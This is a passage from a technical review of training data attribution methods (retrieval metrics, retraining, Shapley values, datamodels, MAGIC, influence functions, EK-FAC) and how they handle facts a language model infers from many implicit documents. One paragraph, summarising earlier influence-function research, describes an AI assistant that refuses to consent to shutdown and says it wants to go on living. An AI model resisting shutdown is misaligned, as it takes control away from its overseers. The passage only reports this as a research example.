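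Giving each thing several names has a similar effect. Akyürek and colleagues wrote the names of their invented entities in four ways, so that "entity-4" might appear elsewhere as "IV-entity", and also reworded the relations between them. On average, 52% of the ten documents that BM25 ranked highest were true sources, against 99.5% for TracIn, a gradient similarity method. However, these facts were explicit. In a test with a latent fact, the model would also have to learn that the names refer to the same thing, and the documents it learned this from would become sources too.

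The third control is to shuffle the values. The experimenter randomly reassigns the distances in the 500 distance documents among the known cities, does the same for any directions, and trains another model on the result. The documents use almost the same words, so BM25 ranks them much as before. But the distances are no longer consistent with any single location, so the model should be unable to name Paris. If an attribution method still ranks these documents above the distractors as strongly as it did for the original model, it is responding to the label or the format rather than to the inference.

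The shuffled documents need their own training run. If they were in the same training set as the true distances, they would be evidence against Paris instead of neutral material, and the model might no longer infer the fact.

### Metrics for a list of sources

Recall@N is the share of a query's N true source documents that appear among the N highest-ranked documents. In the illustrative pool, N is 510 under the construction key. A perfect ranking scores 1. Finding one explicit statement adds only 1/510, so the score depends on how much of the whole evidence set the method finds.

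Precision and recall at a fixed cut-off can differ widely. When Akyürek and colleagues looked at the top ten documents for each query in their invented data, TracIn scored 99.5% on precision but only 8% on Recall@10. Nearly every document it ranked in the top ten was a source, but each query had far more than ten sources. Chang and colleagues use "recall@10" to mean the share of facts for which at least one entailing passage appears in the top ten, so a method could score 100% by finding a single explicit document per fact.

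Reciprocal rank is 1 divided by the position of the highest-ranked true source, and averaging it over queries gives the mean reciprocal rank. Only the highest-ranked source counts, so the metric suits a user who wants one document to read. It measures very little for a latent fact, because a method could rank the Santiago document first, place the other 499 distance documents at random, and still get a perfect score.

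Both metrics depend on how many wrong documents the pool contains. To save computation, Akyürek and colleagues scored only some documents for each query: all the true sources, the top 100 documents from BM25, 100 that share the query's answer and 100 chosen at random. Chang and colleagues tested TRAK, a method that works with compressed gradients, in a similarly small pool and got a mean reciprocal rank of 0.401. When they ranked all 19.6 million sentences in the dataset, the score fell to 0.001. They attribute the low score mainly to how TRAK computes and scales its gradients, a problem the small pool had hidden.

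### Metrics based on retraining

Two other metrics compare a method's scores with the behaviour of retrained models, so they need no list of sources. The linear datamodeling score tests whether the scores predict what happens when the training set changes at random:

1. The experimenter draws many random subsets of the training documents, trains a model on each and records the query's score.
2. For each subset, the experimenter adds up the attribution scores of the documents in it, which gives the method's prediction.
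3. The metric is the rank correlation between the predictions and the recorded scores.

If a single explicit document is the only source of a fact, the scores of models trained on random halves of the training set split into two groups, depending on whether each half contains that document. An attribution method that gives the document a high score predicts this split. If the training set instead contains 500 distances and no explicit statement of the fact, almost every random half keeps about 250 distances, and every model can probably name Paris. The remaining differences between the models' scores are mostly noise, so even a perfect attribution method would do badly on the test. The subsets have to be small enough that some of the models trained on them can't infer the fact.

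A removal curve tests the ranking more directly. The experimenter removes the k highest-ranked documents, retrains the model, measures how far the query's score falls, and repeats this for larger values of k. A steep early fall suggests that the attribution method found documents the model needed. Yu and colleagues use this measure on a dataset of real facts and average each result over eight retraining runs.

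The removal curve should drop as soon as the source document is removed if a fact has one explicit source, but it may stay flat for a long time if the fact is latent. Suppose again that a model trains on ten distances and needs any three. The model can still infer the answer until the experimenter has removed eight of them. A ranking that lists seven distances and then distractors would show no effect for a long stretch, just like a ranking that starts with distractors alone. A ranking therefore scores well only if it puts nearly all the evidence near the top, and finding most of it earns no credit.

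### When the metrics disagree

In a smaller version of the pool, S is the one statement that City 50337 is Paris, D is a distance to City 50337, O is a distance to another coded city, and X is a distractor. Two methods rank the same ten documents as follows.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | S | X | X | O | O | D | D | D | D | O |
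| Method B | X | D | D | D | D | S | X | O | O | O |

By construction, there are five sources: the statement and the four distances. Method A ranks a source first, so its reciprocal rank is 1, but its top five contains no other source, so its Recall@5 is 0.2. Method B ranks a distractor first and the four distances next, which gives it a lower reciprocal rank of 0.5 but a higher Recall@5 of 0.8.

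With an entailment key, the statement is the only source, so N is 1. Method A now scores 1 on both metrics, while Method B has a reciprocal rank of 1/6 and a Recall@1 of 0. Method B no longer gets any credit for finding all the implicit evidence. If the model can produce the answer from either the statement alone or any three distances, removal curves would barely separate the two methods. The answer would disappear after six removals for Method B and seven for Method A.

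Two metrics can rank the same attribution methods in opposite orders. In *DATE-LM*, which evaluates methods using known labels and retraining, the gradient-based method LESS scored higher than plain gradient similarity on mean reciprocal rank for Llama 3.1 8B (0.991 vs. 0.970) but lower on Recall@50 (0.491 vs. 0.626).

Recall@N can also hide a failure. In the full pool of 3,010 documents, a method would score 98% if it found all 500 distances and none of the ten statements, and 2% if it did the reverse. To show how a method treats explicit and implicit documents, an experimenter should therefore report the share of each type that ranked in the top 510.

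## Retraining without the evidence: single documents, groups and random subsets

A retraining experiment can leave out one document, a chosen group or a random half of the training set. All of these removals identify the same document if a fact has a single explicit source, but if the fact is latent, a document's score can be 1, 0 or something in between, depending on which removal is used.

### Removing one document or a group

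The leave-one-out effect of a document d is s(D) − s(D without d), where s(D) is the query's score after training on the whole set D. The two models start from the same parameters and train with the same settings, so a positive difference means the document helped. Doing this for every document in Locations would take 25,226 fine-tuning runs, though the same models could be used for every query.

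Group removal leaves out a set of documents instead of the single document d. Testing one group takes only two training runs, one with the group and one without it, before any repeats. Choosing the group is difficult because n documents form 2ⁿ possible groups. With a planted fact, the experimenter can start by removing the documents written as evidence for it, much as the grammar researchers removed every direct example of a construction.

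Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026), in *MathaMAGICal*, used group removal on an ability that no training document demonstrates. They trained small language models from scratch on web text and synthetic arithmetic. The models saw single operations and several two-step problems, such as multiplying and then adding, but never an addition followed by a multiplication. The test consisted of 200 problems of that missing kind. Starting from a model that could solve 17 of them, the researchers continued training with one type of arithmetic document removed and averaged over three seeds:

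| Documents removed | Problems solved out of 200 |
|---|---|
| A random selection of the same size | 148 |
| Worked examples, with every step written out | 0 |
| Single operations, such as 88 × 2 = 176 | 126 |
| Code that carries out the steps | 139 |
| Descriptions of the steps in words | 144 |

The zero is hard to interpret because the worked examples were the only documents written in the format of the test. Without them, the model may have lost the format rather than the arithmetic. Any group test needs a control like the random removal in the top row, because removing documents also changes the mix of what remains. When the researchers removed some of the web text, the model solved 15 more problems than under random removal, but the change also raised arithmetic from 50% to 57% of the training data.

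### Two ways to learn one fact

Suppose a model can state a fact if it was trained on an explicit document, E, or on both of two implicit documents, A and B. Its score is 1 if it can state the fact and 0 if it can't.

If the training set contains only A and B, removing either one lowers the score from 1 to 0, so each has a leave-one-out effect of 1. If the training set also contains E, removing A or B still leaves E, and removing E still leaves A and B, so the score stays at 1 in every case. All three leave-one-out effects are then 0, even though the text of A and B has not changed.

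The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a team's winnings among its members. To apply it to training data, we add documents one at a time to an empty training set, retrain the model after each addition, and credit each document with the rise in score when it joins. A document's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders. Documents A, B and E can be added in six orders. In four of them, E comes first or second and gets the credit because A and B are not yet both present. In the order A, B, E the credit goes to B, and in the order B, A, E it goes to A. The Shapley values are therefore 2/3 for E and 1/6 each for A and B.

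Another option is to include each document at random half of the time and measure its average effect. E makes a difference unless A and B are both present, which happens a quarter of the time, so its average effect is 3/4. A makes a difference only if B is present and E is absent, so its average effect is 1/4, and the same goes for B.

| Document | Leave-one-out, A and B only | Leave-one-out, all three | Shapley value | Average effect at one half |
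|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | – | 0 | 2/3 | 3/4 |
| A | 1 | 0 | 1/6 | 1/4 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1/6 | 1/4 |

A and B are complementary, because neither raises the score without the other. E and the pair A and B are redundant, because either can replace the other. Leave-one-out effects overstate the total effect in the first case and understate it in the second. With only A and B, they add up to 2, although removing both documents lowers the score by only 1, so the same point is counted twice. With E present, they add up to 0, although removing all the documents still lowers the score by 1. Shapley values always add up to the full difference in score, which makes them attractive for dividing payment among rights holders.

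A developer who wants the model not to know the fact can remove E and either A or B, but removing only A and B does not help. A single number per document cannot express which combinations work.

Four training runs are enough to test two groups, X and Y, for either relationship. The experimenter trains on both groups, on each one alone and on neither, then calculates

s(both) − s(X only) − s(Y only) + s(neither).

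For A and B this is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1, and a positive result indicates complementarity. For E and the pair it is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1, and a negative result indicates redundancy. If E stays in the training set throughout, the result for A and B is 1 − 1 − 1 + 1 = 0. Explicit statements in the data can therefore hide the complementarity between two implicit documents, which is another reason to train a separate model without those statements.

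### Estimating effects from random subsets

A realistic training set has too many subsets to train a model on each one, so random-subset regression trains models on many random subsets and records the query's score for each model. The linear datamodeling score uses the same kind of data. A linear regression, called a datamodel, is then fitted to predict the query's score from which documents were present, and the weight on each document is its attribution score. *DataMIL* (2025), which applies the method to robot training data, includes each example with probability one half, as in the calculation above. With enough runs, the weights for E, A and B approach 3/4, 1/4 and 1/4.

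Additive scores can work very well, at least for images. In *Datamodels*, Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022) trained 300,000 image classifiers on random halves of CIFAR-10, a collection of 50,000 labelled photographs. On new random halves, predictions made by adding up the weights of the included photographs had a correlation above 0.99 with the retrained models' outputs. For half of the test images, removing fewer than 200 photographs chosen using these weights was enough to make the classifier wrong.

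They work less well for E, A and B. Adding up the weights gives a predicted score for each possible training set:

| Training set | True score | Predicted score |
|---|---|---|
| None of the three | 0 | 0 |
| A alone, or B alone | 0 | 1/4 |
| A and B | 1 | 1/2 |
| E alone | 1 | 3/4 |
| E with A, or E with B | 1 | 1 |
| E, A and B | 1 | 5/4 |

The regression gives A some credit even when B is missing and A is useless, and too little credit when B is present. More runs would not help, because this is already the best linear fit. *DsDm* (2024), a paper on choosing training data, notes that the regression reaches the true weights of the linear model given enough runs, but that collecting them takes a lot of computation. Each of the CIFAR-10 classifiers took 17 seconds to train on one graphics processor, and fine-tuning a language model takes far longer.

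Ilyas and colleagues also added a penalty that pushes small weights to zero, because they expected that a prediction would not depend on every training example. That expectation is doubtful for City 50337. If thousands of documents each contribute a little, the penalty could set most of their weights to zero and leave only the documents that happened to get larger weights.

Subset size also affects the results. If each document is present with probability p, the average effect is 1 − p² for E and p(1 − p) for A or B. These effects are 0.99 and 0.09 with subsets of 10%, and 0.19 and 0.09 with subsets of 90%. The Shapley values are the averages of these formulas over all values of p from 0 to 1. Smaller subsets give relatively more weight to documents that work alone. Ilyas and colleagues trained on four subset sizes between 10% and 75% and found that the most useful size varied with the setting.

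### Many copies of each document

Real training sets contain duplicates. Suppose there are ten copies each of E, A and B, and the model still needs only one copy of E, or one of A and one of B. Every leave-one-out effect is then 0, because nine copies of the removed document remain. This is true even if the experimenter first removes all the copies of E.

Copying the documents affects the Shapley values less. In a random order, the first document is a copy of E a third of the time, and it gets the credit. Otherwise it is a copy of A, say, and further copies of A change nothing, so the credit goes to the first copy of E or B to appear, with equal probability. The ten copies of E therefore share 2/3 between them, as before, and the copies of A and of B share 1/6 each. But a single copy of A gets only 1/60, a score that an experimenter who samples orders would have to detect.

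Random halves almost stop working, because the model fails only if a subset contains no copy of E and also lacks every copy of either A or B. That happens in about one in 525,000 subsets. A study with 300,000 models would more likely than not contain no failures, and the regression would have nothing to fit. Including each document with probability 6.7% would solve this, because each kind of document would then be present in half of the subsets. The average effects would be about 0.40 for a copy of E and 0.13 for a copy of A. However, this also discards 93% of the other training data, and the models might fail for reasons unrelated to the fact.

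Another solution is to keep or drop all ten copies together, which restores the original 3/4, 1/4 and 1/4. In Locations, a natural unit would be the five rewordings of one question, or everything about one known city. City 50337 would still have hundreds of units, and perhaps a few would be enough, so the units would have to be larger or the subsets smaller. Rewordings are also not exact copies, and removing four of the five could have an effect of its own, because Berglund and colleagues found that models needed rewordings to use a fact at all.

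Copies also make additive scores a poor guide to which documents to remove. A developer could delete the fact by removing 20 documents, all the copies of E and A. But A and B have equal scores, so a ranking would list their copies after those of E, mixed in arbitrary order. A developer working down the list would remove about 28 documents on average before the model lost the fact.

### How many runs a small effect needs

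Training twice on the same data usually gives different scores, although the calculations so far assume the scores are the same. The random seed sets a new model's initial parameters and the order of its training data. Fine-tuning runs that start from the same parameters can still differ in data order.

Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, measured this noise on image classifiers small enough to retrain with each training image left out in turn. For each image, they compared ten training runs with it and ten without it, taking five checkpoints (saved states) from each run. They then calculated a p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the image has no effect. With random initial parameters, the average p-value was 0.33 for a set of 150 handwritten digits and 0.69 for a set of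 500 photographs. Fixing the initial parameters lowered these to 0.03 and 0.49.

In an experiment closer to how developers fine-tune language models, Nguyen and colleagues trained only a small set of parameters added to a larger image model (a technique called LoRA), with the initial parameters fixed. Even on the digits, the average p-value was 0.79. The test was also lenient, because its formula treats all 2,500 differences between 50 models and 50 others as independent measurements. Some pairs of training and test images did show a consistent effect, and they recommend trusting attribution only for such pairs.

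The standard formula for comparing two averages shows what this noise costs. Let σ be the standard deviation of the query's score between runs on the same data, and let δ be the effect of a removal. To have an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5% significance level, an experimenter needs about

n = 16 × (σ/δ)²

runs with the documents and the same number without them. Suppose σ is 0.2 in log-probability and removing 5,000 evidence documents lowers the score by 2. Suppose also, generously, that every document contributes an equal share.

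| Documents removed | Effect δ | Runs needed on each side |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 2 | A few, to measure σ |
| 500 | 0.2 | 16 |
| 50 | 0.02 | 1,600 |
| 1 | 0.0004 | 4,000,000 |

Redundancy would further weaken the effects of the smaller removals. If the experimenter tested all 3,010 documents in the earlier example pool at the 5% level, about 150 useless ones would by chance appear to matter.

Two methods can reduce the number of runs needed. Random-subset regression uses every run to estimate the effect of every document, since about half of the runs include a given document and half do not, though changes in the other documents add noise. The experimenter can also pair runs, using the same seed with and without the document. If the paired scores have a correlation of 0.9, this takes a tenth as many runs as unpaired training. But training can amplify a small change until two runs with the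 same seed have little in common.

The noise may also be all-or-nothing. *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations* (2023) reports fine-tuning runs that started from identical parameters and differed only in data order. In the two configurations that generalised best, most of the five runs did well on new kinds of images, while one or two did far worse. Similarly, a model might infer a latent fact in some runs and miss it in others. If removing some documents lowered the share of successful runs from 80% to 70%, detecting the drop would take about 290 runs with the documents and about 290 without them.

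A benchmark score can be stable even when the effects of single documents are not. *dattri* (2024), a paper on a software library for attribution, reports that linear datamodeling scores varied little across five training seeds or five draws of random subsets, except for methods that scored near zero. Each score summarises many large removals, which is easier than measuring one small effect. The experiments used small image classifiers, so they are weak evidence of how noisy the scores would be for a language model.

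### Attributing a distribution of models

One way to handle this noise is to include it in the definition of influence. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) treat each training run as a random draw from the distribution of models that a dataset could produce. A document's influence is then some measure of how much removing it changes that distribution. The measures they propose are the shift in the average, the change in the variance, and the Wasserstein distance, which is how far one distribution would have to move to match the other.

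The choice of influence measure can change which document ranks as most influential. In a small curve-fitting example, removing one training point shifted the average prediction the most. Removing another shifted the average only modestly but made the predictions vary far more between runs, and this second point had the largest Wasserstein influence.

This could matter for City 50337. Suppose every run with the full data gives "Paris" a probability of 60%. After a removal, 60% of the runs give it nearly 100%, and the rest spread their probability over many cities, leaving Paris close to zero. The average is still about 60%, so an experimenter who looked only at averages would conclude that the removed documents had no effect.

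Mlodozeniec and colleagues also argue that leave-one-out retraining is "not broken, just noisy". On their account, removing one document changes the distribution so slightly that detecting the change takes many samples, so a poor match with a few retrained models does not prove that an attribution method is wrong. They are right about noise, but for a latent fact the effect of a removal can be exactly zero. If E can replace A and B, removing A leaves the whole distribution unchanged, and more runs would not reveal an effect. The distributional approach can still be applied to a group of documents whose removal does change the distribution.

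### Attributing one exact training run

The opposite approach is to remove the randomness. In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) divide an attribution method's error into error that a better method could eliminate and error from random variation in training. They eliminate the random part by fixing the initial parameters and the data order, then ask how that particular model would have turned out with different data.

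MAGIC works backwards through the training run from the final model's score on the query. At each step, it calculates how that score would have changed if each document in the step had counted slightly more, including the effects on all later steps. Adding up these changes gives each document's exact first-order effect, and the predicted effect of removing a group is the sum over its documents. When Ilyas and Engstrom removed random sets of 1% of the data and retrained Google's language model Gemma-2B, the predictions had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the actual results, while two earlier methods did no better than guessing. Each query takes three to five times as much compute as training the model.

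For a latent fact, MAGIC would solve the problem of noise: an effect of 0.0004 would no longer need millions of runs. It would not solve redundancy or complementarity. To see this, let e, a and b be weights between 0 (document absent) and 1 (document fully present), and let the score be

1 − (1 − e)(1 − ab).

This matches the earlier example whenever the weights are 0 or 1. With all three documents present, slightly changing any one weight has no effect, so the exact first-order scores are all 0. With E absent, A and B each score 1, so the predicted effect of removing both is 2, but the true effect is 1. In a real model the effects would rarely be exactly zero, and precise small scores might still rank the distances above the distractors, but this has to be tested.

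The tests in which MAGIC succeeded were also much less demanding. Removing a random 1% of the Locations data would take out about 50 of the 5,045 documents about City 50337, and the model would surely still identify the city. The interesting test removes all 5,045, which make up 20% of the training set and are all evidence for the same fact. MAGIC's predictions were already less accurate when Ilyas and Engstrom removed a random 20%.

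The method also has trouble with long runs. Lee and colleagues applied it to a model with 86 million parameters over 30,518 training steps, and 45% of the scores overflowed (became too large for the computer to represent). Limiting the size of the intermediate values prevented this, but the scores then barely predicted the results of retraining, with linear datamodeling scores of 0.22 and 0.17 on two seeds. Attributing only 100 steps at a time worked much better, at 0.86 to 0.99 on a model with 152 million parameters. But a 100-step window excludes all earlier training data, so it would miss part of the evidence for a fact that the model inferred over a longer run.

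Another of their results casts more doubt on the idea of a single list of sources. They scored the same blocks of text in runs with different seeds, batch sizes or optimizers (the rules for updating parameters). The rankings were almost uncorrelated across runs (between −0.01 and 0.09), even though each one predicted retraining well within its own run. The types of document at the extremes did carry over. Worked examples and single operations were more than twice as common among the most helpful 5% of blocks as in the data overall, and also among the most harmful 5%. Arithmetic exercises are fairly interchangeable, so documents about a planted label might have steadier rankings. If they don't, a method could correctly identify which distances led one model to infer that City 50337 is Paris and still be useless for the next model trained on the same data.

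Methods that follow the training run need less compute than retraining but have further errors. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared these methods' scores with a retraining test that skips one document at one step and repeats the rest of the run unchanged. The largest avoidable error came from formulas that assumed a simpler optimizer than AdamW, which developers usually use. Correcting this raised the rank correlation between the scores and the test results from 0.33 to 0.67 on Llama 3.2-1B, a small language model from Meta, at the lowest learning rate tested (the learning rate sets how far each step moves the parameters). At a rate 12 times higher, the corrected method reached only 0.28. Errors also grew with the number of steps between the one that used the document and the end of training. Rounding and other hardware effects were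 small by comparison.

These corrections would help distinguish copies that the model read at different times, such as the 80 identical documents for one coin in the Coins task. But a learning rate low enough for accurate scores might be too low for the model to infer the fact. The corrections also still estimate the effect of skipping one document while thousands of others about City 50337 remain in the training data.

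## Influence functions when many documents each contribute a little

Tracing a query back through a whole training run takes several times as much compute as the run itself. An influence function needs only the finished model and estimates each document's leave-one-out effect from the gradients and curvature at the final parameters.

### From a document's weight to the model's answer

Koh and Liang brought influence functions into deep learning from statistics, where they date back to the 1970s. The derivation asks how the finished model would change if one document, d, counted slightly more:

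1. Training has found the parameters with the lowest total loss, so the gradient of the total loss is zero there.
2. The document gets a small extra weight ε. This adds ε times its gradient, g, and the total is no longer zero.
3. The parameters move by some amount Δ to restore the balance. Over a short distance, this changes the gradient of the total loss by HΔ. H is the Hessian, a table of how fast each entry of the gradient changes as each parameter changes.
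4. The parameters settle where the two contributions cancel. Then HΔ + εg = 0, so Δ = −εH⁻¹g.
5. The query's score changes by qᵀΔ, where q is the gradient of the score. (The notation means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results.)

Dividing by ε gives the influence of the document:

I(d) = −qᵀH⁻¹g.

Removing the document corresponds to ε = −1, so I(d) estimates the leave-one-out effect.

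Multiplying by H⁻¹ in effect divides by the curvature. If many documents already hold a parameter in place, the loss rises steeply when that parameter moves, so adding or removing one document hardly shifts it. H⁻¹q is the same for every document, so we compute it once per query and then need only one gradient and one multiplication per document.

### One strong document and a hundred weak ones

Suppose a single number, x, represents how firmly a model links City 50337 to Paris, and its true value is 1. The training set has 100 implicit documents that each carry 1 unit of information about x, and one explicit document that carries 10. A document's information is how strongly it pulls x towards 1. A ridge penalty of 10 pulls x back towards 0, where it was before training. The training loss is then

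½ · 110 · (x − 1)² + ½ · 10 · x²,

which is lowest at x = 110/120 = 0.917. Let the query's score be x itself, so that q is 1. The curvature is 120, the gradient of an implicit document is x − 1 = −0.083, and the gradient of the explicit document is ten times as large. The influence is therefore 0.083/120 = 0.00069 for each implicit document and 0.0069 for the explicit one.

| Documents removed | Sum of influences | Real fall in x | Real fall ÷ sum |
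|---|---|---|---|
| One implicit document | 0.00069 | 0.00070 | 1.01 |
| The explicit document | 0.0069 | 0.0076 | 1.09 |
| 50 implicit documents | 0.035 | 0.060 | 1.7 |
| All 100 implicit documents | 0.069 | 0.417 | 6 |

The influence scores rank single documents correctly. They put the explicit document first, and a developer who could delete only one document should delete that one. But the scores are a poor guide to the size of the implicit documents' effect as a group. Removing the implicit documents lowers x about 55 times as much as removing the explicit document does, while their summed influence is only 10 times as large. Someone who read only the top of the ranking would conclude that the model learned the fact from the explicit document, although removing it lowers x by less than 1%.

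The error comes from dividing by 120. This curvature includes the 100 units that the implicit documents supply, and removing those documents leaves only 20. The implicit documents' gradients sum to 8.33 in magnitude, and dividing that by 20 gives 0.417, which is exactly right.

More evidence makes the problem worse. With 1,000 implicit documents, x rises to 0.990 and removing them all would lower it by 0.490, but their summed influence drops from 0.069 to 0.0096. Low scores throughout a ranking can therefore mean either that the model never inferred the fact or that the training data contained far more evidence than was necessary to infer it. Retraining without the whole group would distinguish these cases.

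Dividing by the remaining curvature is called a one-step Newton approximation. Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) used it in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* to explain how influence functions behave on real groups. They trained logistic regression models, which are much simpler than neural networks, on five datasets. For each dataset they removed 1,700 groups containing between 0.25% and 25% of the examples, and most of the groups were made up of similar examples. The summed influences were often far from the real effects and usually too small, but both put the groups in a similar order, with rank correlations between 0.89 and 0.99.

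The ridge example has the same pattern, since the implicit group's 0.069 is still larger than the explicit document's 0.0069. Koh and colleagues show that influence functions are not guaranteed to rank groups well in general, even for simple models. The ridge example also favors influence functions because each implicit document helps on its own. When documents help only in combination, like A and B in the earlier example, the sum is too large instead.

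With a planted fact, the experimenter knows which group to test and could take the Newton step for it directly. The step requires a new curvature estimate without the evidence for each group, so the method is impractical for someone searching through all possible groups. The step is exact only if the loss is quadratic, as in the ridge example. A language model trained without the evidence about City 50337 may be too far from the original model for a single step to reach.

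### Evidence about something else

An influence function can also credit a document whose gradient is orthogonal to the query's. Suppose a model learns two numbers, x and y. One document gives their sum as 1, another gives y as 0, and the query asks for x. Neither document alone determines x. With a ridge penalty of 1 on each number, training gives x = 0.4 and y = 0.2.

The document about y has a gradient only in y, and the query depends only on x, so comparing their gradients directly gives the document a score of exactly 0. But if we remove the document and retrain, x falls from 0.4 to 0.33. The influence formula gives the document a score of 0.04, which is less than the real effect of 0.067. This score is nonzero because the other document mentions both x and y, which creates an entry in the Hessian linking them.

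Latent facts often have this structure. In Parity Learning, a document about B + C can help determine A if other documents connect all three variables. In theory, influence functions therefore have an advantage over gradient similarity on implicit evidence. The advantage disappears if the method drops the linking entries to save computation.

### What the formula estimates for a real network

The derivation assumes that the loss has a single lowest point, that training has reached it, and that H has an inverse. Neural networks generally meet none of these conditions. *Steering by Influence* (2026) explains that many parameter settings can fit the data equally well, and that developers usually stop training before the model reaches any of them, which leaves the formula undefined. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, says that influence functions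 in their original form perform poorly in practice.

Researchers get around this by replacing H with the Gauss-Newton matrix, G, a version of the curvature that is never negative. They then add a small constant, λ, to the curvature in every direction. This step, called damping, ensures that the inverse exists.

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, investigated what the modified formula measures. They removed single training examples from several kinds of network and divided the gap between influence and retraining into five parts:

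- Retraining starts from the initial parameters, while an influence function starts from the trained ones.
- Damping keeps the parameters close to where they were.
- If the original training stopped early, a retrained model may also change because it trains for longer.
- An influence function extrapolates in a straight line from a tiny change in weight.
- Software solves the equation for H⁻¹q only approximately.

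The starting point, the damping and the early stopping accounted for most of the gap. Bae and colleagues argue that these are not errors, because they only show that an influence function answers a different question from retraining. They call the answer to this question the proximal Bregman response function. It describes the parameters θ that minimise

(1/N) Σ D(f(θ, xᵢ), f(θₛ, xᵢ)) + ε · L(d, θ) + (λ/2) · ‖θ − θₛ‖²,

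where θₛ stands for the finished model's parameters and N is the number of training documents. The sum penalises changes to the model's predictions on the training data, using a measure of difference called a Bregman divergence. The middle term is the loss on document d with its extra weight, and the last term penalises moving the parameters far. In words, the question is how the model would adapt to one document counting more or less if it had to keep its other predictions, and its parameters, about the same.

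The modified formula approximates the proximal Bregman response well. In tests of five networks on handwritten digits, influence scores had correlations of 0.81 to 0.99 with that response, but −0.55 to 0.45 with retraining from scratch. A poor match with retraining therefore doesn't show that the influence scores were calculated badly.

This defence is less helpful for a latent fact, where we want to know what happens without the whole group. Bae and colleagues found that the error from straight-line extrapolation rose sharply as they removed more examples. In the ridge example, extrapolation is the only source of error, because the loss has a single lowest point and every other step is exact.

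### EK-FAC

The Hessian of a model with 810 million parameters has about 6.6 × 10¹⁷ entries, far too many to store, let alone invert. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, made the calculation feasible for language models with up to 52 billion parameters. They used an approximation called EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature), which works as follows:

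1. It starts from the Gauss-Newton matrix instead of the Hessian.
2. It treats each layer of the network separately and ignores curvature that links parameters in different layers.
3. Within a layer, it builds one table of how the layer's inputs vary together and another of how the gradients at its outputs vary together. It combines the two tables to approximate the layer's curvature. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, this replaces about 280 trillion entries with about 34 million.
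4. It finds the main directions of variation in the two tables and measures the curvature along each combined direction again, using real gradients. This is the eigenvalue correction.
5. It adds the damping to each of these curvatures and divides by the result.

Ignoring the links between layers could be a problem for implicit evidence. If a model stored x in one layer and y in another, EK-FAC would drop the entry that connects them, and the document about y would again score 0. Grosse and colleagues also calculated influence only for the layers that process each word's representation separately, leaving out the attention layers, which move information between words. Their method would miss any part of the link between City 50337 and Paris that is in the attention layers.

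In tests on the 810-million-parameter model, EK-FAC's scores correlated more strongly with the proximal Bregman response than a plain product of gradients did. They were about as accurate as scores from LiSSA, an older method that approximates H⁻¹q over many iterations, and took much less time to compute when there were several queries. The researchers did not check the scores against retraining because it would have taken too much compute.

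EK-FAC makes the curvature practical to approximate, but each document still needs its own gradient, and computing gradients for an entire pretraining corpus would take as much compute as pretraining. Grosse and colleagues therefore sometimes used a version of BM25 to select 10,000 passages per query before computing gradients. They warn that this favours passages that share words with the query and could hide the most abstract connections. In Mixture of Functions, the functions have no names to search for, so the filter could remove the evidence before the influence function scored it. Grosse and colleagues also scored unfiltered samples of at least 10 million passages, sharing each gradient between many queries. An experimenter with the 25,225 documents in Locations could score them all.

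### Early results on large models

Grosse and colleagues studied four pretrained models with 810 million to 52 billion parameters. In one query, an AI assistant is asked to consent to being shut down and refuses, saying it would like to go on living and learning. For the smallest model, the 20 most influential passages shared short strings of words with the query but had little to do with its meaning. The largest model's top 20 had themes similar to the query's, though few of the same words. The first came from a science-fiction story about a computer called Hal, and the second described a man struggling to survive in a desert.

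Translated queries gave a similar result. In the smallest model, English passages had almost no influence on Korean and Turkish versions of a query, but their influence grew with model size. These results date from 2023, and the models were much smaller than the best of that time. They still matter for implicit documents, because a method that could only match words could not find evidence expressed in different terms.

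Grosse and colleagues also restricted the calculation to different parts of the network. For the statement that economists often measure inflation with the Consumer Price Index, the top passages for the lower and upper layers named the index. The top passage for the middle layers discussed other economic indicators but didn't mention it. An experimenter looking for implicit documents might therefore want separate scores for the middle layers. But they judged relevance by reading the passages, so their results show which passages score highly but not which ones the model needed.

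Single passages had little influence. For the queries tested on the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of passages accounted for between 12% and 52% of the total positive influence. The researchers concluded that the models had learned these answers from many passages together. They may well be right, but the ridge example shows that low scores are weak evidence for this, because explicit statements repeated many times would also score low. For the opening sentence of *Anna Karenina*, the top passage quoted the sentence exactly but had an influence of only 0.009. The model had probably seen many copies of it.

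A test with invented facts raises more concern about using influence functions for latent facts. Grosse and colleagues wrote short passages about a fictional Republic of Astrobia and calculated how much training on each would influence the model's answer "Zorald Pfaff" to the query "The first President of the Republic of Astrobia was". Passages that mentioned the office before the name had high influence, even when reworded. When the name came first, the influence was much lower, and removing the rest of the sentence didn't change it, so the remaining influence seemed to come from the name alone rather than the fact.

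Removing "Zorald Pfaff" from a passage altogether reduced the passage's influence almost to zero. This is reasonable for Astrobia, because a passage without the name is no evidence for that answer. But the distance documents for City 50337 are evidence that the city is Paris, even though they never contain the word "Paris". If influence functions mainly credit documents that contain the answer in the right position, they will miss most implicit evidence.

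The test doesn't settle this, because the passages were not part of the training data and the model had never learned who governed Astrobia. Once a model has linked City 50337 to Paris, a distance document might affect the same parameters as the answer. Grosse and colleagues also note that influence functions describe only small changes around the final parameters. A model might learn to use a fact in either order through larger changes during training, which the scores don't capture. Grosse and colleagues expect the method to miss major reorganisations of what a model has learned, and working out a latent fact could involve one.

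### A negative result and its explanations

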